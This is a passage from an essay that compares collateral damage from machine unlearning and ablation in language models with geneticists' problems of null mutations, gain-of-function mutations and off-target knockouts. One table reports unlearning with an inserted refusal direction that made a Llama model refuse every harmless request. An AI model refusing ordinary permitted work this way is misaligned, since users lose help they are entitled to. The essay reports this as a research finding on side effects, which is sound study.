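Language models show the same correlation. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning changed a model's answers more on retained examples whose activations were closer to those of the forget set. *GONE* (2026) compared the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones, and found a 10 percent gap in the probability that the changed model gave to the right answer.

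Shared representation would explain these results, but so would at least three other things.

The simplest explanation is that the nearby texts may contain some of the forgotten knowledge. An article about vaccines can repeat a fact from an article about viruses, and a model that has forgotten the fact should predict both articles worse. In that case the apparent side effect is the intended effect, and the boundary between the two sets was in the wrong place.

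Nearby knowledge may also get less protection. In the Zephyr experiment, for example, the general encyclopedia articles in the retain set may have protected history and music better than introductory virology.

Finally, the algorithm may cause the damage, and similarity may only determine where it occurs. Dolgova and Stich (2026) tested this in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* by comparing unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model also lacks the forgotten examples, so any extra damage in the unlearned model must come from how the algorithm removed them. When they made a classifier forget the digit 9, the digits with activations closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained model.

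Dolgova and Stich worked out why in a simple case. Take a linear regression, in which each example is a vector x and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of its entries. The researcher removes one example, x_f, by gradient ascent. Each step changes the weights along the direction of x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q changes only to the extent that x_q points the same way. On average, and ignoring a term that shrinks as the data set grows, the extra loss compared with retraining is

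extra loss ≈ k(x_q · x_f)²

where k is the same for every retained example. If the vectors have length 1, a retained example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one has a squared similarity of 0.81. An example with a similarity of 0.3 has 0.09, so it suffers only a ninth as much. A plot of damage against similarity would look like excellent evidence for entanglement, yet retraining would have caused none of this damage.

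Dolgova and Stich trace the problem to the targets that these algorithms impose. If a researcher deletes only some of the pictures of one class, a retrained model may still recognise the deleted pictures because it was trained on similar ones. An algorithm that gives the deleted pictures random labels instead trains the model to misclassify them, and the error spreads to similar pictures. Extra training on the retain set can correct the errors on retained pictures without correcting those on new pictures that resemble the forgotten ones. When Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small classifier trained on similar retained pictures, the unlearned model behaved much more like the retrained one, particularly on pictures similar to the forget set.

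That improvement came from applying a better algorithm to the same original model, so the model's entanglement hadn't changed. Sharing still mattered, because the error spread to other pictures through the shared structure. A better algorithm can avoid that kind of damage, but not the damage that follows from losing the knowledge itself, which would occur even if the removal were perfect.

### One hundred forget sets

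Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, carried out one of the broadest surveys of how damage spreads in language models. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then ran three algorithms, gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget.

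After each run, the study compared the model's perplexity with its original value on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. For Llama under gradient ascent, perplexity rose on average to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same topic and 2.42 times on the other topics. For both models and all three algorithms, the average increase was largest on the forget set, smaller on the same topic and smallest on the other topics.

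Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set to 12.85 times its original value. NPO and UNDIAL raised the two models' perplexity on that set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times the original. NPO and UNDIAL also did less damage elsewhere, but that isn't necessarily a virtue, because a model whose perplexity on the forget set has risen by 5 percent has barely forgotten anything.

To compare runs that forget by different amounts, Su and colleagues calculate a collateral damage ratio:

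ρ = ln(perplexity after / before, on the evaluation text) / ln(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so ρ is the rise in loss on the evaluation text divided by the rise on the forget set. It is 0 when loss on the evaluation text did not change and 1 when it rose as much as loss on the forget set.

For Llama under gradient ascent, the ratio calculated from the averages above is ln 2.42 / ln 5.20, or about 0.54, for distant topics and about 0.81 for the same topic. Su and colleagues compute the ratio separately for each pair of forget set and evaluation set, so the average of their ratios may differ from these figures.

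Forgetting 50 passages on one topic raised the loss on unrelated topics by more than half as much as on the passages themselves. If this background damage affected every topic equally, it would account for about two thirds of the damage within the same topic, leaving only a third to be explained by similarity. These runs used gradient ascent without a retain set, so general damage to the model likely caused much of the background damage.

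A multiple-choice test supports this reading. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the forget set, 3.6 points on questions about the same topic and 2.9 points on questions about other topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but accuracy fell only slightly more on the same topic than on other topics. Su and colleagues ran this test with only one model and one algorithm.

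For the gentler algorithms, ρ is harder to interpret because its denominator is small. If perplexity rises by 5 percent on the forget set and 2 percent elsewhere, ρ is about 0.41, although neither change would matter much to a user.

Su and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the damage before running an algorithm. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set by 80 features, such as the length of the passages and the distance between the two sets after a separate model turned their sentences into vectors. They trained three kinds of statistical model on these features and tested them on topics left out of the training. The best of the three explained 53 to 87 percent of the variation in ρ, depending on the language model and algorithm.

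One topic was also set aside entirely. On that topic, the best of the three predictors explained between 58 and 89 percent, but nobody would know in advance which one to trust. For Qwen under gradient ascent, the three explained 26, 50 and 75 percent.

The distance between the centres of the two sets was the most informative single feature, and damage was lower when that distance was greater. But for gradient ascent and NPO on Llama, a predictor that used only the positions of the centres did clearly worse than the full one. Features such as passage length added information, which suggests that vulnerability to unlearning depends on more than topic.

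These predictions could help a developer decide which topics to test most carefully or where to add retain texts. They can't show whether shared representation causes the damage, because the features describe the texts, not the language model's internals. Two passages about viruses have similar features whether a model represents them with the same neurons or completely different ones.

### Separating biology during training

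An unlearning experiment consists mainly of a model, data and an algorithm. Zhao and colleagues varied the data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) also varied the data in *Memorization Sinks*, making small models memorise either ordinary children's stories or random strings of tokens. They found that removing the stories damaged the models' general predictions more. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, changed the algorithm by keeping its updates out of directions the model uses for closely matched harmless texts.

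These results all fit the idea that shared representation causes damage. But stories differ from random strings in more than entanglement, and a new algorithm may be better for several reasons at once. A more direct test would hold the data and algorithm fixed and vary how much the model separates the two kinds of knowledge.

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia. Biology articles supplied about 3.7 percent of the tokens, and the researchers encouraged some of the models to keep biology separate from everything else.

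They used selective gradient masking, a technique from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) that reserves a small group of weights for one subject. In these models, this group was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Ordinary training computes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on a text (the gradient), then adjusts all the weights accordingly. With selective gradient masking, the training procedure depends on the text.

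| Text | What the procedure does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Runs the whole model, then sets the gradients of all other weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10 percent of the other articles | Switches the reserved weights off while the model processes the text | All other weights |
| The remaining 90 percent of the other articles | Trains normally | All weights |

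The procedure reinforces itself. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved some weights for Spanish. When they turned the masking off, the gradients from Spanish text were still mainly in those weights. Because of this effect, called absorption, biology in an article labelled as medicine may also end up largely in the reserved weights.

Shilov and colleagues designed the technique so that a developer could delete the reserved weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues left those weights in place and used the technique only to create models with different degrees of entanglement. One model had ordinary training throughout, and the other five used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training steps.

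To check that this worked, the researchers took 1,024 test examples from each of three groups: biology, closely related topics such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over each example and used three measures to compare the groups' distributions. One was Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score. The other two, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, are standard measures of the distance between two distributions.

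By all three measures, biology moved further from the other groups as the share of masked training rose. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 percent, so three models were fairly entangled and three were more separated. The related topics and the rest also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this, since articles on medicine contain a fair amount of biology.

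They then made every model unlearn biology with three algorithms. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization also trains on the retain set, but pushes the weights as far as it can from their starting values. RMU scrambles the activations on biology texts. They ran each algorithm with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting.

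A model that forgets less usually suffers less damage to its other abilities, so the comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting fixed. Wybitul and colleagues measured how much the loss on the retain texts had risen when the loss on biology was 0.4 above its starting value, an increase that multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the rise in retain loss was about four times smaller in the three most separated models than in the model with ordinary training. Under weight divergence regularization, it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the standard errors overlapped.

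RMU harmed retained knowledge about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularization did, so a fourfold reduction in that harm made little absolute difference. The model with 20 percent masked training also broke the pattern by doing about as well as the separated models. The result for weight divergence regularization may be weak because its loss has no term for biology. The model forgets biology only because nothing preserves that knowledge as the weights change, so separating it from other knowledge may help less.

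The related topics are a harder test because the algorithms never trained on them, either to remove or to protect them. Under weighted gradient ascent, damage to medicine, chemistry and environmental science was again about four times lower in the separated models. Under weight divergence regularization, the models ranked in the same order, but their error ranges overlapped. Under RMU there was no clear order, and the damage was so small that differences between the models would have been hard to detect.

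This is much stronger evidence of causation than any correlation between topics. Every model was trained on the same articles and underwent the same unlearning, so neither the texts nor the algorithm can explain why the separated models did better.

The training procedure changed more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It concentrated biology in a few weights, and where knowledge is stored may itself affect unlearning. It also trained the model to work without those weights, because they were off for a tenth of the other articles. Results from Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this training matters. They confined memorised stories to reserved neurons by masking only gradients, and removing those neurons harmed predictions on other stories because the rest of the network had come to rely on them. Models with more masked training may therefore be harmed less when unlearning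 disturbs the biology weights, even if their representations of biology and other subjects overlap just as much.

One could separate these explanations by masking a different subject, such as music, and then making the model unlearn biology. If biology still became easier to remove, the benefit would have to come from some general effect of masked training.

The measurements also have gaps. The entanglement scores describe the last of 16 layers, while RMU changed weights in layers 5 to 7. The five random seeds varied the unlearning but not the original training, so there is only one trained model for each level of masking. An odd model, like the one at 20 percent, could be an accident of its training run. The experiment also covers only one subject, in models far smaller than those people use every day. I still expect the direction of the effect to hold elsewhere, but the factor of four is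 too specific to generalize.

### Which facts survive unlearning

Entanglement may also affect how well a model forgets the target itself. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a network that linked people, places and events mentioned together in the source texts. They then scored each prompt by the names it contained:

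score = sum of (number of mentions × 0.85^h)

Here h is the number of links between the named item and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter and a character two links away, each once, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

The four models tested had 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the models recalled facts better when the prompt had a higher score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. This may have little to do with shared structure, because central characters also appear more often in the training text, which gives a model more chances to learn about them.

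The effect of unlearning depended on the algorithm. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to replace specific answers with generic ones. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so highly connected facts were still the most likely to survive. The other algorithm combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. It made the correlation negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so highly connected facts were the least likely to survive. This reversal appeared for both subjects and in all four models.

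Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the answers but leaves the model's route to them intact, whereas gradient ascent damages the weights that hold the facts. In their account, a highly connected fact shares its weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages it repeatedly. Dolgova and Stich describe a similar spread of damage, but here it affects knowledge the researchers wanted to remove. If this account is right, a highly connected subject could be hard to remove with one algorithm and easy to remove with another.

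To test whether the relationship was causal, they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score. Raising the score increased the rate of factual answers from 11 to 69 percent after WHP, but reduced it from 13 to 4 percent after gradient ascent. Lowering the score had the opposite effects.

Those are large changes, but the rewriting altered the prompts, not the models. One original prompt was "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle." The new version named the spell, two of the friends, a house and the battle. A different response could therefore reflect this added information rather than the way the model stores its knowledge.

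The starting rates are also puzzling. Before any rewriting, the models treated with gradient ascent gave factual answers to 37 percent of the high-scoring prompts and only 13 percent of the low-scoring ones. With a negative correlation, the low-scoring prompts should have had the higher rate, so the prompts chosen for this test may not have been typical of the full set.

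## Lost function and inserted signals

WHP and gradient ascent probably left opposite patterns of surviving facts partly because WHP replaces the answers it removes with generic ones. Many removal methods add something in this way. Geneticists encountered the problem early, because a mutation can give a gene new effects as well as stop it from working.

### Muller's classes of mutation

Around 1930 the American geneticist Hermann Muller and others irradiated fruit flies with X-rays and recorded how their eyes, wings and bristles changed. In 1932 Muller sorted the mutations by what they did to the gene's function. He told the classes apart partly by changing the number of copies of the gene (Warnecke, 2026, *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?*). *Apricot* and *eosin* flies have paler eyes than normal flies, but extra copies of the mutant gene make their eyes redder. The mutant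 gene must therefore still promote red pigment, but more weakly than the normal gene. Muller called such a mutation a hypomorph. He called a mutation that abolishes the function an amorph, which geneticists now usually call a null.

Muller's other classes cover mutations that add something. A hypermorph strengthens the normal function, an antimorph works against it, and a neomorph has an effect that the normal gene never had.

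| Class | Example | Expected effect of an extra normal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Amorph | *tso1-5* in the plant *Arabidopsis*, which leaves no detectable RNA from the gene | Relieves the defect |
| Hypomorph | *apricot* in fruit flies, which makes the eyes paler | Relieves the defect |
| Hypermorph | L596I in the human gene *TRPV4*, which makes an ion channel open more often | Worsens the defect |
| Antimorph | *tso1-1* in *Arabidopsis*, which deforms the flowers | Relieves the defect, at least partly |
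| Neomorph | *Antp73b* in fruit flies, which puts legs on the head | None |

The fly with legs on its head has a rearranged chromosome. According to *Homeotic Genes*, a stretch of DNA has flipped and placed the gene *Antennapedia* next to another gene's promoter, the sequence that switches a gene on. The promoter activates *Antennapedia* in the wrong place, so legs grow where the antennae should be. The normal gene isn't active in the tissue that forms the eyes and antennae, as *Allocation of distinct organ fates from a precursor field requires a shift* notes, so it can't be what stops antennae from turning into legs. Someone who mistook the mutation for a loss of function would wrongly conclude that this is the normal gene's role.

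Antimorphs are harder to spot because they look like severe losses. *Recessive Antimorphic Alleles Overcome Functionally Redundant Loci to Reveal TSO1 Function* compares several mutants of one *Arabidopsis* gene. Plants with *tso1-5*, or with a mutation that cuts the protein short, have normal flowers but set few seeds. Plants with *tso1-1*, which changes a single amino acid, have badly deformed flowers, so the altered protein does more harm than a missing one.

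A faulty protein can do more harm than a missing one by joining a complex and disabling it. Suppose a complex needs four copies of a protein, and half of the cell's copies are faulty. Only (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen, of the complexes will contain no faulty copy. Deleting one of the two gene copies would instead leave the cell with about half its normal supply of the protein.

The *Arabidopsis* study still takes the deformed flowers as evidence of what the gene normally does. It argues that the null mutants' flowers look normal because other genes can do the same job, and that the altered protein overcomes those genes too. That may well be right, but the deformed flowers alone can't establish it, because a protein that interfered with some unrelated process could deform them just as badly. A mutant phenotype is a reliable guide to a gene's normal role only if the mutation removes function and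 adds none.

The same mutation can count as a gain or a loss, depending on whether one considers part of the protein, the whole protein or the cell. The *TRPV4* mutation lets more ions through the channel by loosening a molecular latch that normally favours the closed position. Warnecke also describes a mutation that gives a glucose transporter a new attachment to another protein, which carries it to the wrong part of the cell, so the cell loses a transporter.

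### How geneticists test for a null

The classical test compares an animal with two mutant copies of a gene to an animal with one mutant copy and a deletion in place of the other. If the mutation is a true null, the two animals should look the same, since neither has a working copy of the gene. If the animal with the deletion is worse off, the mutant copy must still work partially. If that animal is better off, the mutant copy is itself harmful.

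Researchers can also compare a mutation with known nulls. Fewer than 45 percent of young worm larvae grow into fertile adults if they carry either of two deletions in the gene *ten-1* that geneticists regard as nulls. *C. elegans ten-1 is synthetic lethal with mutations in cytoskeleton regulators* reports that over 70 percent do so with a third mutation, *et5*, which therefore can't be a null. All three mutations kill about 6 percent of embryos, so a researcher who examined only embryos would have missed the difference.

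The fly gene *Hairless* is a similar case. Geneticists had described one of its alleles, *H2*, as amorphic (null) because of its effect on bristles and wing veins. *Generation of New Hairless Alleles by Genomic Engineering at the Hairless Locus* reports that nearly 90 percent of the expected pupae appeared when *H2* was paired with an engineered null, but only 24 percent when another allele, *HP8*, was used instead. Two true nulls should have given the same result. An allele can evidently look like a null in one trait but not in another, so a single test may not show whether a removal is complete.

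Residual activity is hard to exclude, so the safest null alleles are deletions of the whole gene. *TP53* gives the tumour-suppressor genes *PTEN* and *RB1* as examples, because some cancers have lost both copies entirely.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation has no equivalent of a deleted gene. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to replace that output with another value. Researchers use five main replacements.

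| Ablation | What replaces the component's activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | The component's average activation over many inputs |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on an edited version of the same input, such as the same sentence with different names |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's output least |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. They define the constant, a*, as

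a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the intact model's output, and M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. L measures the distance between the two outputs, and E averages that distance over inputs. In practice, gradient descent adjusts a, starting from the component's mean activation.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with 0, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value to the model. Suppose a head writes a number between 9 and 11 into the residual stream, depending on the sentence. Only the variation around 10 carries information about the sentence. Replacing the output with 10 removes that information. Replacing it with 0 also removes it, but shifts the stream by about 10, which may push the inputs to later layers outside the range they had in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) deliberately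 uses zero ablation despite this shift, as an aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed, while spoofing inserts false information. The value that replaces a component's output may make the model respond as if it had received a different input, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and produce activations that never occurred in training.

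Their simplest example is a classifier that uses one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output would be 50 percent for each label, and the loss, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component mattered equally in both cases, so only the replacement can explain the difference.

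They then prove that optimal ablation does the least damage of any method whose replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this condition. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. If a method draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input, its average loss is simply the average of g over the values it draws:

Δ = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt

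The inequality holds because a* is defined as the value that minimizes g, and an average of g can't be smaller than its minimum. The same argument applies to zero and mean ablation, where A is a single fixed value.

All of these methods delete all the information the component carried about the input, because the replacement value is unrelated to the input. The extra damage, Δ − Δ_opt, therefore can't come from deletion, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because an edited sentence shares most of its words with the original, so its activation can still carry some of that information.

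The remaining damage, Δ_opt, may include more than the effect of deletion. If a component always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with, so even the best constant will pass some false information to later layers. Δ_opt can also understate a component's importance, because a carefully chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model never used for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely in a complex task, because unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

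### How much of the damage is spoofing

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation. By this measure, spoofing, the insertion of a misleading signal, accounted for nearly nine tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation and two thirds of that from mean ablation.

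These ratios probably don't apply to the name-mover heads. The known procedure for this task uses only 26 heads, so the median component may contribute little to it. Such a component has little information to delete, so almost any damage from ablating it will be spoofing. But side effects often involve this kind of component. Setting a head to zero could damage arithmetic even if the head matters only for names, and the damage would look like evidence of a shared representation.

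Optimal ablation would reduce this risk only if the researcher chose a new constant for each ability. A constant that suits sentences about Mary and John may send a misleading signal in arithmetic, so reusing it there could bring the spoofing back.

Li and Janson also tested circuits, small sets of components and connections that can perform a task, by ablating everything outside them. Of the best 1,000-connection circuits they found, those tested with optimal constants had 62 percent lower loss than those tested with means and 88 percent lower than those tested with resampled values.

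Later work mostly agrees that the choice of replacement changes the size of an effect but often leaves the ranking of components intact. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) found that zero and mean ablation ranked a model's layers similarly but gave different amounts of damage. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the most important for recalling facts whichever replacement was used. Gong and colleagues got a stable ranking of heads in the indirect-object task with zeros, means, resampled activations and random noise. In Li and Janson's results, however, the ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

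The most encouraging result for the study of side effects comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1 percent of neurons, replaced those neurons' activations with counterfactual ones, and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same area and 2.5 percent on tasks in other areas. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The inserted values are therefore unlikely to explain the tenfold difference, although they may account for some of the 2.5 percent drop.

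Smaller differences can disappear when the ablation method changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked slightly better on the kind of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but it vanished under zero ablation and wasn't significant in any model under mean ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations, not to real specialization. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence in the larger models because their accuracy fell below 0.4 percent, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear.

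Replacing a component's output can even make the component look essential when the model could do without it. Suppose two heads each add 1 in favour of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Removing either head leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays the same. Replacing either head's output with −1, its value on a sentence with the opposite answer, brings the total to 0 and changes the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which replacing any one of several components with its value from another input changes the decision, but deleting any one of them from the weights doesn't.

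The main challenge to optimal ablation is about its usefulness for finding circuits, and comes from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one standard search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations as replacements, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, where 0 means the circuits match the model perfectly. This result doesn't contradict the proof, which is about measuring damage. *MIB* also evaluated all the circuits by counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way, and it used a simplified version of the optimal method. Still, the result gives little reason to expect optimal constants to find better circuits than means do.

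### Unlearning with a chosen direction

Changes to the weights can also insert signals, some more than others. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged the weights of a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, and compared setting them to zero with setting them to the average of their matrix. The results were nearly the same because that average is tiny compared with the weights it replaced. Zero is therefore a fairly ordinary value for a weight, even where it is unusual for an activation, but the damaged layer can still send misleading output to the layers after it.

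RMU inserts a signal by design, because later layers must process its random vector whenever a forbidden subject comes up. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond forgetting* what would happen if the vector were meaningful instead of random.

They looked for directions in activation space that correspond to concepts. To find the direction for truthfulness, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations on true answers from those on false ones, and used its weights as the direction. They then made several models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge by training them to add this direction to their activations on the forget texts. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a random direction. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

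| Model and behaviour | Direction chosen | Before unlearning | After, random direction | After, chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, right answers on TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, right answers on TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, negative reviews labelled correctly | Positive sentiment | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, capitals given for a bare country name | Naming capitals | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
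| Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused | Refusal | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions, and the scores here are from its single-answer multiple-choice version. Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4 percent to 25.6 percent with the random direction and 28.2 percent with the truthfulness direction. These drops are similar, but only the truthfulness direction made the model more truthful.

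The two Llama models are a starker example. They scored 34.0 and 31.8 percent on the hazardous questions, and 62.7 and 62.5 percent on MMLU. A developer who checked only those two exams would have thought the models almost the same, although one refused nearly 5 percent of harmless requests and the other refused all of them. The refusal score is a crude measure because it counts stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", but that is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

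Dang and colleagues also added the truthfulness direction to the original models' activations, without changing any weights. Truthfulness scores rose as they made the added vector larger, but the models didn't selectively forget the hazardous material. The improvement in truthfulness therefore doesn't depend on forgetting.

The random direction is an imperfect control. Dang and colleagues prove that a random vector will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to any particular concept. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Zephyr-7B, their bound gives at most about a 1.2 percent chance of a cosine above 0.05 or below -0.05. But a vector can be perpendicular to truthfulness and still disrupt something else. Mistral-7B labelled 90 percent of positive reviews correctly before unlearning with a random vector, and gave no valid label for 93 percent of them afterwards. Ordinary RMU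 also uses a random vector, so some of its side effects may depend on which one the researcher drew.

We can learn little from these side effects about where a model stored the forgotten knowledge. Each comparison used the same original model and forget texts, so the hazardous knowledge started in the same place, but truthfulness, sentiment and refusal changed according to the direction the researchers inserted. If a model becomes more truthful after unlearning virology, that is evidence of how its later layers respond to a truthfulness signal, not evidence that virology and falsehood shared neurons. Similarly, legs on a fly's head are evidence of what *Antennapedia* can do in tissue where it is normally inactive.

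Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask the knowledge, by preventing the model from reaching information that its weights still contain. In that case, any side effects would have a cause other than the loss of the stored knowledge.

To learn about storage from RMU, a researcher could repeat the unlearning with many random vectors and set aside any side effect that appeared with only some of them. Geneticists compare independent mutations in one gene for a similar reason. The remaining side effects would be more likely to reflect shared structure, but the researcher would still need a control, because any large disturbance at the same layer might cause them. Words from the forget set in ordinary questions could also trigger the same failure whichever vector the researcher used.

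## Off-target damage

Researchers who use RMU choose the signal they insert, but a removal can also harm parts of the network they didn't intend to change. This off-target damage is an intervention artifact, because a cleaner removal of the same part would not cause it. In pleiotropy, by contrast, the removed part had several uses, so even a perfect removal would have several effects.

Geneticists have more than once credited a gene with an effect that came from a neighbouring gene or from the tool they used.

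### A second missing gene

Caspase-1 is an enzyme that helps immune cells release interleukin-1β, a protein that promotes inflammation. Lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the surface of many bacteria, can cause lethal shock in mice. In 1995 researchers reported that mice without the caspase-1 gene survived a dose that killed normal mice. Immunologists concluded that this kind of shock depends on caspase-1.

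Kayagaki and colleagues (2011) overturned that conclusion in *Non-canonical inflammasome activation targets caspase-11*. They noticed that genetically unmodified mice of a common laboratory strain, 129, released too little interleukin-1β in response to some bacteria. The strain carries a natural mutation that disables the gene for a related enzyme, caspase-11, and the published caspase-1 knockouts had started from strain 129 stem cells.

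Geneticists normally remove such leftovers by crossing the knockout mice with another strain for many generations, because chromosomes swap pieces whenever an animal makes eggs or sperm. That didn't work here because the two caspase genes are so close together that a swap almost never separates them. The broken caspase-11 gene stayed with the knockout, so the mice lacked both enzymes.

To find out which loss mattered, Kayagaki and colleagues knocked out caspase-11 alone, and also gave the double mutants a working caspase-11 gene. Losing caspase-11 protected mice from the lipopolysaccharide, but losing caspase-1 alone did not. Caspase-1 was necessary for releasing interleukin-1β, so researchers using the old knockout had correctly linked that phenotype to caspase-1 but had wrongly linked lipopolysaccharide resistance to its loss.

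The original edit had hit its target exactly. The fault was in the starting material, so inspecting the edited gene would not have revealed it. A network researcher could make the same mistake by comparing an unlearned model with an "original" that had different training beforehand, and blaming unlearning for every difference between them.

### Three knockouts of *MRF4*

In 1995 three laboratories independently knocked out *MRF4*, a mouse gene involved in forming muscle, each aiming to abolish its function completely. The mice lived in one laboratory, all died in another, and had an intermediate outcome in the third. Each laboratory alone would have reached a clear conclusion about whether a mouse needs *MRF4*, and the three conclusions would have contradicted each other.

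If *MRF4* was equally absent in all the mice, its absence can't explain why they differed. In *Know Your Neighbors*, Olson and colleagues (1996), who included members of the competing laboratories, proposed that altering *MRF4* had probably disturbed another muscle gene, *Myf5*, to a different extent in each line. The two genes are only a few thousand DNA letters apart. The mice that fared worst made no detectable *Myf5* RNA and had the same severe rib defects as the *Myf5* knockouts of the time.

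Yoon and colleagues (1997) then tested the two milder lines by breeding mice with an *MRF4* knockout on one chromosome and a *Myf5* knockout on the other. If the *MRF4* knockout had not affected the neighbouring *Myf5* gene, these mice would still have had one working copy of *Myf5*. But more of them died and their ribs were worse, so even the mild *MRF4* knockouts must have weakened *Myf5*. Some *Myf5* knockouts also damaged *MRF4*, which later changed how geneticists interpreted the double knockout of *MyoD* and *Myf5*.

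Comparing gradient ascent with NPO on the fictional authors follows the same logic as comparing these three lines. Agreement between removals is weaker evidence than disagreement, because independent attempts can share a flaw. For example, a second caspase-1 knockout made from strain 129 cells would have seemed to confirm the wrong conclusion about shock.

### Harm from the tool

Researchers inject zebrafish embryos with morpholinos, a type of synthetic strand used to knock down genes. Some injected embryos lose many cells, particularly in the developing nervous system, which can suggest that the brain needs the targeted gene.

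In *p53 Activation by Knockdown Technologies*, Robu and colleagues (2007) showed that morpholinos can cause this cell death whatever gene they target. The strands activate p53, a tumour suppressor that can make a stressed cell kill itself. When the researchers also knocked down p53, the unwanted cell death diminished, but the effects of losing the target gene remained. For example, loss of the gene *chordin* causes some cell death of its own, and this persisted with p53 knocked down.

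Knocking down p53 as a control can hide a real effect if losing some other gene kills cells through p53. When the knockdown prevents the damage, it shows that the damage went through p53, but finding out what caused it takes a further comparison, such as a proper knockout of the gene being studied.

CRISPR provides a more orderly case, because the damage increases with something researchers can count. They direct the enzyme Cas9 to cut DNA at a chosen site, and the cell's imperfect repair usually disables the gene there. In a screen, they do this to thousands of genes in cancer cells and call a gene essential if cutting it stops the cells from growing.

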